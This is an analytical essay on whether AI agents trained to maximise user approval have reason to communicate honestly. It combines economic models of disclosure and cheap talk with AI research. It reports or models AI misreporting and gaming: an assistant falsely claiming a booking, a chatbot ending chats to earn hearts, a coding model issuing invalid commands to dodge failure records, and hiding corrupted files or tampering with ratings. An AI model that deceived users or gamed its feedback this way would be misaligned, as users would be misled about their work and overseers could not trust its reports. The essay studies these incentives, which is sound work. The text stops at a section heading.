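# Are agents that optimise for user approval given reason to communicate honestly?

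## What is an approval-maximising agent, and what would honesty be?

An approval-maximising agent is a system that chooses whatever brings it the most recorded approval from the people it works for. The idea matters in practice because developers now train AI systems partly on user ratings, such as a thumbs-up under an answer or a heart on a message. A rating measures the user's opinion of the work, which can differ from the work's actual value to them, and users often cannot check that value. Whether an agent that pursues ratings has reason to tell users the truth depends on how closely their opinions match the work's value, and on whether the agent gains more by keeping those opinions accurate or by misleading users.

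In this debate, the user is the person who wants something done, and the agent is the system that does it. True reward is how good the agent's work is for the user, whether or not the user can tell. The approval signal is the user's rating, which takes almost no effort to give. The link is the relation between true reward and recorded approval.

True reward needs a fixed standard, because an agent might change what the user wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), which describes a DeepMind platform for studying agents that interfere with their own feedback, uses the user's idealised preferences as they stood before any manipulation. Its example is a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games. The user's tastes become easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. Ratings go up, but true reward does not, because the user would not have endorsed the change beforehand.

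### Forty corrupted files

Suppose a company asks an assistant to move its files from an old server to a new one. Partway through, the assistant finds that 40 of the files are corrupted. The manager who ordered the job will review the result and rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The assistant can repair the files, which takes work, or report them. It can also hide them, for instance by leaving them out of its summary, or persuade the manager not to care about them. If it can write to the database that stores the ratings, it can alter the rating.

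Damage of this kind is fairly common. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long editing jobs, using documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, even the strongest models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, through a few severe errors that they did not flag. The figure doesn't show whether the models noticed the damage and kept quiet. The AI Incident Database lists a case from July 2025 in which Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, reportedly overwrote all but one of a user's files while trying to move them into a folder that did not exist. That assistant did report the loss, calling it an "unacceptable, irreversible failure".

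### Why developers train on ratings

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it tries. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers don't have to specify what a good response looks like, as long as they have a way to score one.

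In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people. In the usual version, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then use its predictions to train the language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the comparisons serve as a proxy because nobody knows how to write human preferences down as a formula.

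Lambert puts the cost of paid comparisons at hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) points out that user ratings are free to the company that runs the model. They allow continuous training, and they suit the business because pleasing users tends to keep them on the platform.

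These signals are also plentiful. The code editor Cursor has a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, which produces many accepted and rejected suggestions. Even rare signals can be collected in large numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave on a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but the training set included 100,000 of these reactions.

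Han and colleagues say that hearts are a stand-in for users' real satisfaction, which they do not claim to optimise. Their results support this caution. When they gave hearts the heaviest weight in training, the rate of hearts in a live test rose by 28%, but the model's average helpfulness score, from a reward model built on expert annotators' comparisons, fell by 16%. The reward model that predicted hearts was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and the model had started ending conversations when users didn't want to stop.

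Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), another Meta team, build chatbots that play characters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they found that user signals were noisy even after extensive filtering, so they kept trained annotators as the main source of reward and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples.

### Trained on approval, or seeking it?

Training an agent on approval does not necessarily make it seek approval, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion.

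A strict approval-maximiser aims only for recorded approval. If altering the manager's rating is the surest way to get a thumbs-up, it alters the rating. It is honest only when honesty helps it get recorded approval.

A different agent pursues true reward and treats approval as evidence of it. Manipulating approval would be pointless for this agent, because a thumbs-up won by hiding the 40 files would give it no evidence about whether the manager is well served. *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, an online essay, sketches a design for an agent that learns this way from an evaluator's rewards.

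Training on approval can also shape an agent without necessarily making it pursue approval. Reward determines which behaviour training strengthens, but not what the resulting system pursues. That might be approval, usefulness, tasks that look finished, or nothing stable, and experiments are needed to find out which. The farewells in Meta's test illustrate how hard this is to identify. In some conversations, the model said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This looks more like a habit that had once earned hearts than a calculated attempt to get them.

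An "approval-directed agent", an idea of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is different from an approval-maximising agent, despite the similar name. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains the difference. An agent that maximises the score a human gives it has a motive to manipulate the human into giving a high one. An approval-directed agent judges each plan by what the human, as yet unmanipulated, would think of it now, so a plan to brainwash the human would be judged badly. A person cannot inspect every plan a fast system considers, so the design needs a learned substitute for the person's judgement, and Byrnes offers no settled way to get one.

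### Cheap to give, cheap to say

People call both approval and talk "cheap", but in different senses. Approval is easy for the user to give. A manager who glanced at the folder list can click thumbs-up as easily as one who opened every file, and the record will look the same. Unverified statements are easy for the agent to make, and saying "all files moved successfully" takes no more effort when it is false.

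How carefully users give approval is separate from how easily they can check the agent's claims. A programmer may approve responses carelessly even when the agent's claims about its code are easy to test by running the code. A client may pay for a slow, careful review and still have to take the agent's word for whatever the review cannot cover.

An approval-maximising agent is most likely to deceive users when lying is easy and they rate the agent before they can discover the lie. Williams and colleagues built a simulated booking service in which the assistant's attempt to reserve a table returns an error that the user never sees. After training on simulated users' ratings, the assistant told users that it had booked the table, and it received a good rating before anyone went to the restaurant.

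### Honesty as an effect on the user

An agent communicates honestly when its reports bring the user's estimate of the work closer to the truth, including by disclosing faults. If the manager believes that every file arrived intact but 40 did not, an honest report corrects that belief by disclosing the 40.

This standard requires more than avoiding false sentences. If the agent says nothing, the manager stays mistaken. Selective emphasis can make the mistake worse. "Every folder is in place and the file count matches" may be entirely true and still make the manager more confident in something false. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) uses a similar standard, counting output as dishonest if, to win approval, it is strategically incomplete or distorts how confident the system is.

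*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer honest if the agent believes it and truthful if it is true. Developers usually cannot read a system's beliefs, so they can reward only truthfulness. The paper argues that this is often enough to encourage honesty, since an agent rewarded for true answers does best by giving the answers it thinks most likely to be true. The argument is weaker when the people giving the rewards make mistakes. Random mistakes may do no harm, but an agent that has learned what causes the mistakes may gain by exploiting them. For example, honesty is still worthwhile on average if a manager occasionally clicks the wrong button, but an agent whose manager never opens subfolders can hide the corrupted files in one.

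The two definitions can conflict. An assistant that sincerely but wrongly reports 400 corrupted files is honest by the belief-based definition, even though its report moves the manager's estimate further from the truth. If the manager already fears that 400 files are lost, the lie that none are lost brings the estimate closer to the true figure of 40, but it would be perverse to call that lie honest. The effect-based definition works best when the agent knows about a fault and the user thinks too well of the work, as with the 40 files, because a lie that all is well then cannot bring the user's estimate closer to the truth.

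### Where the link can break

Between the state of the files and the rating in the database, a good deal has to go right.

The manager has to see the relevant facts. Scott Emmons, who has studied the problem formally, explained in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), that RLHF optimises the reward people estimate from what they observe. A fault that leaves no trace in those observations does not lower the agent's approval. Hiding the corrupted files breaks the link here. This is concealment, which means keeping a fact about the work from the user so that approval stays high.

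The manager also has to judge those facts by beliefs and wishes that the agent has not distorted. This judgement can go wrong even without interference. Williams and colleagues note that people reward answers that support their own biases, and that they may rate an answer before its bad effects appear. An agent manipulates users when it changes their beliefs, feelings or choices to raise approval, in ways that do not serve them. For example, the assistant might talk the manager out of caring about the 40 files by calling them worthless duplicates. This is manipulation if the claim is false and the assistant makes it for the sake of the rating. If the files really are worthless duplicates, saying so is honest and useful.

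Finally, the manager's judgement has to be recorded accurately. Cursor's engineers had a problem with this while training Composer, their coding model, on users' responses. Their system at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes. Composer had exploited a gap in the recording without changing how the recording worked. Reward tampering in the full sense changes how approval is produced, recorded or computed, so that it no longer reflects the user's judgement. Kumar and colleagues model this formally with a function that can corrupt feedback on its way to the agent.

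For the company's files, the options come out like this:

| What the assistant does | Files still corrupted | What the manager thinks | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the files | 0 | The files are fine, correctly | Up |
| Reports them | 40, until someone acts | 40 files need attention, correctly | Depends on how the manager takes bad news |
| Hides them | 40 | The files are fine, wrongly | Up, unless the fault surfaces first |
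| Talks the manager out of caring | 40 | The damage hardly matters, wrongly | Up, if the persuasion works |
| Alters the rating | 40 | Anything at all | Up on the record |

An assistant can combine some of these, for example by repairing 30 files and reporting ten, or by repairing the easy ones and hiding the rest. An approval-maximiser prefers one row to another only because of the last column. The entries in that column depend on how much effort a repair takes, whether the manager will open a bad file before rating the work, and who can write to the database.

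## Why might seeking approval lead an agent to tell the truth?

A strict approval-maximiser has no preference for honesty, so it has reason to tell the truth only if truthful reports earn better ratings than misleading ones. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually by modelling a salesman or expert who advises a customer. The speakers in these models care only about what the listener does, but some still tell the truth. Whether they do depends mostly on what the listener knows and can check.

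### A user who knows how the agent behaves

Suppose the server move damages files in three jobs out of ten. A job is worth 10 to the manager if the move damages no files, and 0 if damage goes unnoticed. If the assistant reports the damage, someone restores the files from a backup and the job is worth 8. The manager rates each job at its expected value.

An assistant that always hides damage gives a clean summary every time. A manager who knows this learns nothing from the summary, so they put the chance that the files are intact at 70% and give a rating of 7. An assistant that always reports damage gets a 10 for seven jobs in every ten and an 8 for the other three, which averages 9.4. Each assistant's average rating equals the average value of its work, so hiding damage lowers an assistant's average rating by 2.4 points.

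*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that an agent's behaviour looks, on average, exactly as good as it is if the person giving feedback knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and updates beliefs correctly by the rules of probability. The policy, π, is the complete rule by which the agent acts in every situation. In the paper's notation, J_obs(π) = J(π), where J is the average true value of what the agent does and J_obs is its average value as it appears to that person.

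In the proof, the person sees some evidence after each job, works out how likely each possible course of events is, and rates the job by its expected value. The estimate may be too high for one job and too low for another. But the person's probabilities account for how often this policy produces this evidence, so averaging them over all the evidence gives the true frequency of each course of events, and the errors cancel. Lang and colleagues remark that such a person could give correct feedback without observing the work, by calculating how well the policy does on average.

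An agent with a user like this can raise its approval only by raising true reward, so it has a reason to be honest whenever honesty is useful, such as when a report leads to a repair. If nobody could restore the files, both assistants would average 7 and neither would have a reason to change.

Lang and colleagues call the assumptions behind this result unrealistic. The manager would need to know what the assistant does in every situation, including those that leave no trace. The rest of their paper doesn't depend on this result. In their main analysis, the person interprets the evidence the same way whatever the agent's policy is, so an agent can gain by making its work look better than it is.

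The result also needs a rating that rises in step with the user's estimate, and a thumbs-up doesn't do this. Suppose files survive intact in only 40 jobs out of 100, and the manager clicks thumbs-up when the chance of intact files is at least two-thirds. An honest assistant gets 40 thumbs-ups. An assistant that also reports 20 of the 60 damaged jobs as clean gets 60, because 40 of its 60 clean reports are true, which is exactly two-thirds. The manager can know this policy in full and still have good enough reason to click thumbs-up for every clean report. The manager's knowledge still limits the deception, since an assistant that called every job clean would get no thumbs-ups.

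### An agent that can prove what it says

A user who doesn't know the agent's habits may still be able to check its evidence. For example, the agent could give the user a list of checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that show whether the file has changed.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can say as much or as little as he likes, but buyers can check any statement for free afterwards, so he cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best by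 stating the true number.

Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose, for example, that the server move leaves 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 corrupted files, each equally likely, and that the manager gives a lower rating the more corrupted files they expect.

1. If the assistant never disclosed anything, the manager would expect 20 corrupted files, the average. An assistant with 0 or 10 would do better by proving it.
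2. Silence now means 20, 30 or 40, which averages 30. An assistant with 20 does better by proving it.
3. Silence now means 30 or 40, which averages 35, so an assistant with 30 discloses too.
4. Only an assistant with 40 corrupted files is left, and the manager reads its silence correctly.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model of a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. Given the salesman's motives, the buyer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that skepticism is full disclosure.

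This is probably the strongest argument that seeking approval can produce honesty, because it assumes so little goodwill. Grossman assumed a seller who has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, to give the seller as much reason as possible to hide things. The argument also applies to staying silent, which would be the easiest way for an assistant to conceal the 40 files.

This argument requires the user to notice that something is missing. Milgrom says his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A manager who has never heard of checksums would infer nothing from their absence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. The buyer allows for this but never sees the rest. Likewise, a manager who reads only three lines of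 a long report should expect them to be the three most favourable.

Producing proof may also take effort. Suppose that effort is as bad for the assistant as the approval it would lose if the manager expected 12 more corrupted files. An assistant with 0 or 10 corrupted files would still disclose the number. One with 20 would stay silent, because disclosing would leave it as badly off as if the manager expected 32, while silence leaves the manager expecting 30. Assistants in the two worse cases would also stay silent, so the manager couldn't tell the three cases apart.

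Small costs need not have this effect. If proof costs the equivalent of four files, every step of the argument still holds. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost is so high that some speakers would rather let the listener think the worst of them. It cautions that partial disclosure may also be possible, in which case how much the user learns depends on how suspicious they already are. If proof costs the equivalent of eight files, for example, an assistant with 30 discloses to a manager who already takes silence to mean 40, but stays silent with one who takes it to mean 35.

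Uncertainty about what the agent knows is harder to overcome. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) explains that when a speaker may not have the information, the listener cannot tell concealment from ignorance. Suppose the assistant checks the files on only half of its jobs. If it finds 30 or 40 corrupted files and says nothing, the manager cannot distinguish it from an assistant that never checked. Even a manager who reasons perfectly will estimate about 24 corrupted files from its silence. Language models are often in this position. When Laban and colleagues found damage that models had not flagged, the models could have been concealing it or unaware of it.

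Thumbs-up ratings further weaken the argument. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that unravelling requires a listener who responds to every small improvement in the news. If the manager clicks thumbs-up whenever the expected damage is below 25 files, an assistant that always stays silent always gets a thumbs-up, because the average damage is 20. Even an assistant with a perfect result gains nothing by proving it.

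Real people are also less suspicious than Grossman's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. An approval-maximiser trained on the ratings of trusting users could likewise learn to withhold bad news. Those users are unlikely to become more sceptical if they never find out what the agent left out.

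### An agent that will need approval again

A user who discovers a lie can withhold approval from then on. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) makes the commercial version of this argument. As *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the model, sellers expect future prices to exceed the cost of production, and they keep quality high to protect those profits. Without the expected profits, a seller would lose nothing by driving customers away.

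Suppose that hiding the 40 files gains the assistant one point of approval today, but the manager finds out and takes half a point off every later job. If the assistant gives each job 90% of the weight of the one before, its future losses add up to 4.5 points, so hiding the files loses it more approval than it gains. If it gives each job only 30%, the losses come to about 0.2 points, and it hides the files. An agent that cares only about its present rating also hides them, because it gives later jobs no weight.

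How well this works also depends on whether the same users keep coming back. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) mentions two results on repeated communication by a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth is. When both speaker and listener stay for the long run, Margaria and Smolin proved a "folk theorem", meaning that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. When a long-lived speaker faces a series of short-lived listeners, Best and Quigley found that the speaker can credibly reveal only which broad category the truth falls into. A chatbot that serves a stream of strangers is closer to the second case.

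The threat to withhold approval must also be believable. After discovering a lie, the manager may still need the assistant, and both may prefer to carry on as before. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies repeated communication in which the two sides can abandon a punishment they would both rather avoid. It assumes that after every round each side can see essentially the whole strategy the other used. This includes what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different, which few users could find out from a conversation.

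Reputation restrains an agent only if the agent gets a signal when it loses approval. In the booking simulation by Williams and colleagues, users gave their ratings too early to reflect any lost approval. A dissatisfied user who quits a service may not give a thumbs-down either. The company loses a customer, but a model trained only on ratings gets no signal from that loss.

### Claims that nobody can check

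The sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models can withhold facts but cannot lie. The case for honesty is much weaker when the user cannot check a statement and the agent faces no penalty for making it, a situation economists call cheap talk.

In the simplest case, every type of agent wants the highest rating it can get, whatever the quality of its work. Suppose that "all files moved successfully" earned a better rating than "40 files are corrupted". Assistants with corrupted files would then also say that all files had moved successfully. A rational manager would learn nothing from the sentence and would ignore it. The manager would not be deceived, but an assistant with perfect work could not get credit for it.

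An agent whose interests partly match the user's can credibly share some of what it knows. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that such an agent in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth is in. Suppose that the quality of a piece of work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that the agent wants the user's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. The most informative report it can credibly make has two grades, "poor" for anything below 0.3 and "good" for anything above.

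The cut-off is 0.3 because an agent whose work is worth exactly that has no reason to prefer either report. A user who hears "poor" estimates the quality at 0.15, and one who hears "good" estimates it at 0.65. The agent would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. Agents with worse work prefer to say "poor", because "good" would overshoot what they want. If the agent wanted an estimate 0.25 or more above the true quality of its work, even two grades would be impossible. A strict approval-maximiser is well beyond that point, because it wants the highest estimate it can get.

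Lipnowski and Ravid ask what a speaker can convey if its preferences don't depend on the facts. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and 0 if neither passes. The lawmaker wants to be at least three-quarters sure that a reform is good before passing it.

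If the lawmaker always followed the think tank's advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2, making its advice worthless. But there is an equilibrium in which the advice carries some information. The think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is the good reform, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right three times in four, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent about passing it, and the lawmaker passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 therefore gives the think tank an average payoff of 1, the same as recommending reform 1, so it has no reason to change its strategy. Lipnowski and Ravid conclude that such a speaker gains credibility by making its self-serving messages less informative.

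The think tank does worse because it can't prove which reform is good. If it could, it would get 2 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 1.5. An approval-maximiser in this position would want its user to be able to check what it says.

Sometimes the speaker has no stake in the point at issue. Lipnowski and Ravid also discuss a seller who wants to sell one of several products but doesn't care which, and so can credibly tell the buyer which is best. Similarly, an assistant that has written three drafts gets the same thumbs-up whichever one the user picks, so it could honestly say which is strongest, but it could not credibly say that the strongest draft is any good.

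These informative outcomes are fragile because they need a speaker who is exactly indifferent between its messages. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, finds that persuasion by such speakers is generically impossible when the listener is uncertain of their preferences. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that only some of the informative outcomes survive when the speaker's wishes depend slightly on the facts. Nobody knows a trained language model's preferences exactly, if it has stable ones, so users can't count on it being exactly indifferent.

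### Padding that fools nobody

Even when the user isn't fooled, an agent may spend effort on appearances. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) models an employee whose ability becomes known gradually through performance. The employee's wage depends on the employer's estimate of that ability, so the employee has a reason to influence what the employer learns. Economists call this kind of influence signal jamming. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the model and reports that its results stay qualitatively the same.

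Holmstrom's employee can influence the employer by working harder, which may be useful. A simpler version uses padding that is worth nothing to the user, such as rows of green ticks in the assistant's summary. Let x be the amount of padding. It raises the apparent quality of the work, and so the rating, by x, and costs the assistant x²/2 in effort. The manager cannot tell padding from quality, but expects some amount of it, x̂, and subtracts that from the rating. The assistant's net gain from padding is

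x − x̂ − x²/2.

When the assistant has already added x units of padding, one more unit adds 1 to the rating and takes x units of effort, so the assistant keeps padding until x = 1. The manager's discount doesn't affect this choice, because the assistant cannot change it. A manager who understands the assistant's motives therefore expects x̂ = 1. The padding and the discount cancel, so the manager judges the work correctly, but the assistant has wasted 1/2 a unit of effort.

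| | Assistant doesn't pad | Assistant pads by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager subtracts nothing | 0 | +1/2 |
| Manager subtracts 1 | −1 | −1/2 |

The assistant would be better off if it never padded and the manager never discounted, but it cannot bring this about just by stopping its own padding. A manager who expects padding would keep subtracting 1, so honest work would look worse than it is. Whatever the manager subtracts, the assistant does better by padding.

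A manager who knew the assistant's actual policy would subtract exactly as much as the assistant padded, and would stop subtracting if the assistant stopped padding. The assistant's net gain would be −x²/2, which is highest when it doesn't pad (x = 0). For the same reason, Lang and colleagues' result requires a user who knows the policy itself. That user's beliefs change whenever the agent's policy changes, so the agent cannot secretly depart from what the user believes. A user who only has a correct expectation is equally accurate as long as the agent does what they expect, but their expectation stays the same when the agent secretly does something else.

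Many users fall between these two cases, because they learn about an agent from experience. Suppose the manager finds out after each job how much padding it contained, and subtracts that amount from the next rating. Each unit of padding then raises today's rating by 1 and lowers the next one by 1. If the assistant gives the next job a weight of δ relative to today's, it pads by 1 − δ, which is 0.1 when δ is 0.9 and 1 when δ is zero. Training that scores each response without counting its effect on later ratings puts the agent in the same position as an assistant with a δ of zero, even if its users become more sceptical over time.

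## What happens when a problem is costly to fix?

The models above take the quality of the work as given and predict what the agent will say about it. But an assistant that finds 40 corrupted files can often repair them. Whether an approval-maximiser does so depends on how much effort the repair takes, compared with reporting the damage or covering it up.

### Fix, disclose or hide

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the three options compare. Suppose the assistant knows about the damage and measures everything in units of approval. Work that looks clean earns A, while reporting the damage without repairing it earns a smaller amount a. Repairing the files subtracts c, and hiding the damage subtracts k. The manager discovers a cover-up with probability q, in which case the assistant gets −P instead of A.

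| Choice | Expected approval, less costs |
|---|---|
| Fix | A − c |
| Disclose | a |
| Hide | (1 − q)A − qP − k |

The last line equals A − q(A + P) − k, so a cover-up costs the assistant q(A + P) + k on average. Hiding beats fixing if this is less than c. It beats disclosing if this is less than A − a, the approval that the assistant gives up by reporting bad news. If ties go to honesty, the assistant hides exactly when

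q(A + P) + k < min(c, A − a).

Let A = 10, a = 4, P = 10, k = 0 and q = 0.1. A cover-up then lowers the assistant's payoff by 2 on average, so hiding the problem earns 8, while disclosing it earns 4. If repairing the files lowers the payoff by 1, fixing them earns 9, so the assistant fixes them. If the repair lowers the payoff by 5, fixing them earns 5, so the assistant hides the problem, even though the manager is just as watchful.

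The next table shows how likely discovery must be before the assistant stops hiding the damage.

| Cost of repair, c | Lowest q that stops hiding | What the assistant then does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Fixes |
| 2 | 0.10 | Fixes |
| 5 | 0.25 | Fixes |
| 6 | 0.30 | Fixes or discloses |
| 20 | 0.30 | Discloses |

As the cost of repair rises to 6, hiding a fault becomes the agent's best option over a wider range of q. Above 6, disclosing the fault is a better honest option than repairing it, so the range stops widening, even for a fault that nobody could repair.

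### Kinder ratings and harsher ones

The manager could give more approval for bad news. If a rises to 9, the assistant with the costly repair discloses the damage, because disclosing earns 9, compared with 8 for hiding it and 5 for fixing it. The manager then knows about the files but must find someone else to repair them. This may not matter much if there is a backup, but it matters more if the assistant also stops making cheap repairs. When a repair costs 1.5, the assistant makes it if a is 4, but if a is 9 it reports the damage without repairing it.

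In this example the best value of a is 8. Disclosing then earns as much as hiding, and the assistant still makes the repairs it would have made anyway, which are those that cost less than 2. But the best value depends on q, which is higher for faults that are easier to discover. Suppose the manager discovers a certain kind of fault 40% of the time. If a is 4, the assistant repairs such faults whenever the cost is below 6. If a is 9, it repairs them only when the cost is below 1. Giving more approval for bad news therefore leads the assistant to disclose faults that are hard to find, but also to repair fewer of those that are easy to find.

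A harsher penalty doesn't have this drawback. With q at 0.1 and c at 5, the assistant repairs the files if P is at least 40. If q is 0.01, P must be at least 490. However, a harsh penalty also gives the assistant more reason to hide things well. With P at 40, an assistant that could cut q from 0.1 to 0.02 by spending 1 unit on a better cover-up would earn 8 from hiding and 5 from fixing.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating rules out such penalties, because a thumbs-down is the lowest rating the manager can give. If a thumbs-up is worth 10 and a thumbs-down 0, then P is 0, and the costly repair needs a q of at least 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the manager also gives a thumbs-down for disclosed damage, the assistant gets the same rating for owning up as for being caught, so hiding the damage at no cost beats disclosing it unless discovery is certain.

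### What a repair costs an agent that never gets tired

A human worker may dislike the extra effort of a repair, but an agent that cares only about approval has a reason to avoid one only if it would give up approval it could otherwise have had. Suppose the assistant may make 100 tool calls, and repairing the files takes 50. If it could use those 50 calls on a second job that earns 5 units of approval, it gives up those 5 units by making the repair. If it has no other use for the calls, it gives up nothing, and it makes the repair even when discovery is very unlikely. Limits on time, computing power and response length work the same way. A repair may also put approval at risk, for example if it could break something that the manager would notice.

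Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that finishing a task takes more effort as the task gets harder or more tedious, while claiming to have finished still takes little. They suggest that limited budgets worsen this conflict between doing the work and claiming it is done. They also cite research in which agents trained on short tasks stopped early even when they could have continued, so an agent may still treat a repair as demanding after the original limit is gone.

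### Effort moves to what users can measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their attention between several tasks. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the basic skills that the tests measure.

Another example is a contractor who remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The contractor enjoys working up to a point, so for a fixed wage he will put in some hours and divide them as the homeowner likes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, each hour spent on detail costs the contractor some of the bonus, so he spends all his time on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among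 contracts that pay a wage plus a fixed rate for measured performance, the best one here has no bonus.

In the server move, a manager who rates only what they see rewards a complete folder list but not the condition of the files inside, just as a bonus for finishing on time doesn't reward attention to detail. A constant rating, the equivalent of a fixed wage, wouldn't help, because a strict approval-maximiser would gain nothing from good work and a model would learn nothing from training on it.

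Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which affect its rating. Let w be an aspect's true value to the user, r its weight in the rating, and λ the degree to which the rating drives the agent. The agent then behaves as if the aspect were worth

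- λr + (1 − λ)w if it affects the rating
- (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

Suppose there are two aspects, each with a true value of 1, and only the first affects the rating, with a weight of 1. The agent has 100 units of effort, and quality rises with the square root of effort. An even split would serve the user best. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 units on the rated aspect and 20 on the other. If λ is 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1. A strict approval-maximiser has a λ of 1 and spends nothing on the unrated aspect.

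Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. They prove that the share of aspects that evaluators cover falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

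This result assumes that each aspect needs its own check, which is often untrue. Comparing checksums before and after the server move would reveal corrupted files whichever combination of tools had damaged them. The basic model also assumes that each aspect of quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for tasks that make each other easier, and find that rewarding the measured task is then more desirable. If an assistant had to open every file to produce the folder list, rewarding the list would make the damage easier to find.

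### The mechanic's customer

Car owners face a similar problem when they can't judge what is wrong with their cars. Economists call such a repair a credence good, meaning a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer with either a minor or a major problem. A cheap repair fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive repair fixes either. A dishonest mechanic can do too little, do too much, or do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one.

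Suppose customers can't tell which repair they got and have no redress if the car still doesn't run. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the mechanic always does the cheap repair and charges the same price whatever the problem. Customers who understand this will pay at most (1 − h)v − d, where h is the chance of a major problem, v is the value of a working car and d is the cost of a diagnosis. If v is 10, h is 0.3 and d is zero, they pay at most 7. This matches the rating a manager gave earlier to an assistant known to hide all damage. If even the cheap repair costs the mechanic more than customers will pay, the market collapses.

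A customer with a major problem does find out when the car won't start, but by then the mechanic has the money. Similarly, q in the model above counts only discoveries made in time to affect the agent's approval.

The mechanic has no reason to cheat if both repairs cost the same (c = 0). Otherwise customers need some protection. A liability rule that forbids doing too little still lets the mechanic do a minor repair and charge for a major one. If customers can check which repair they got, for instance by asking for the old parts, the mechanic can no longer overcharge like this but will still favour the more profitable repair, so honesty requires both repairs to be equally profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that mechanics will set such prices themselves if customers are alike and must go through with the repair after the diagnosis. They suggest that garages' uniform hourly rates may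 be an example.

An agent gets the same thumbs-up whether a repair takes five tool calls or 500, so it gets less for its effort when the repair is harder. Users could give more approval for harder repairs, but unless they could check the difficulty, the agent would gain by exaggerating it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes simulated markets in which language models played both experts and consumers. Under a liability rule, the experts always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes. Every consumer still approached an expert.

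### Unfinished work reported as done

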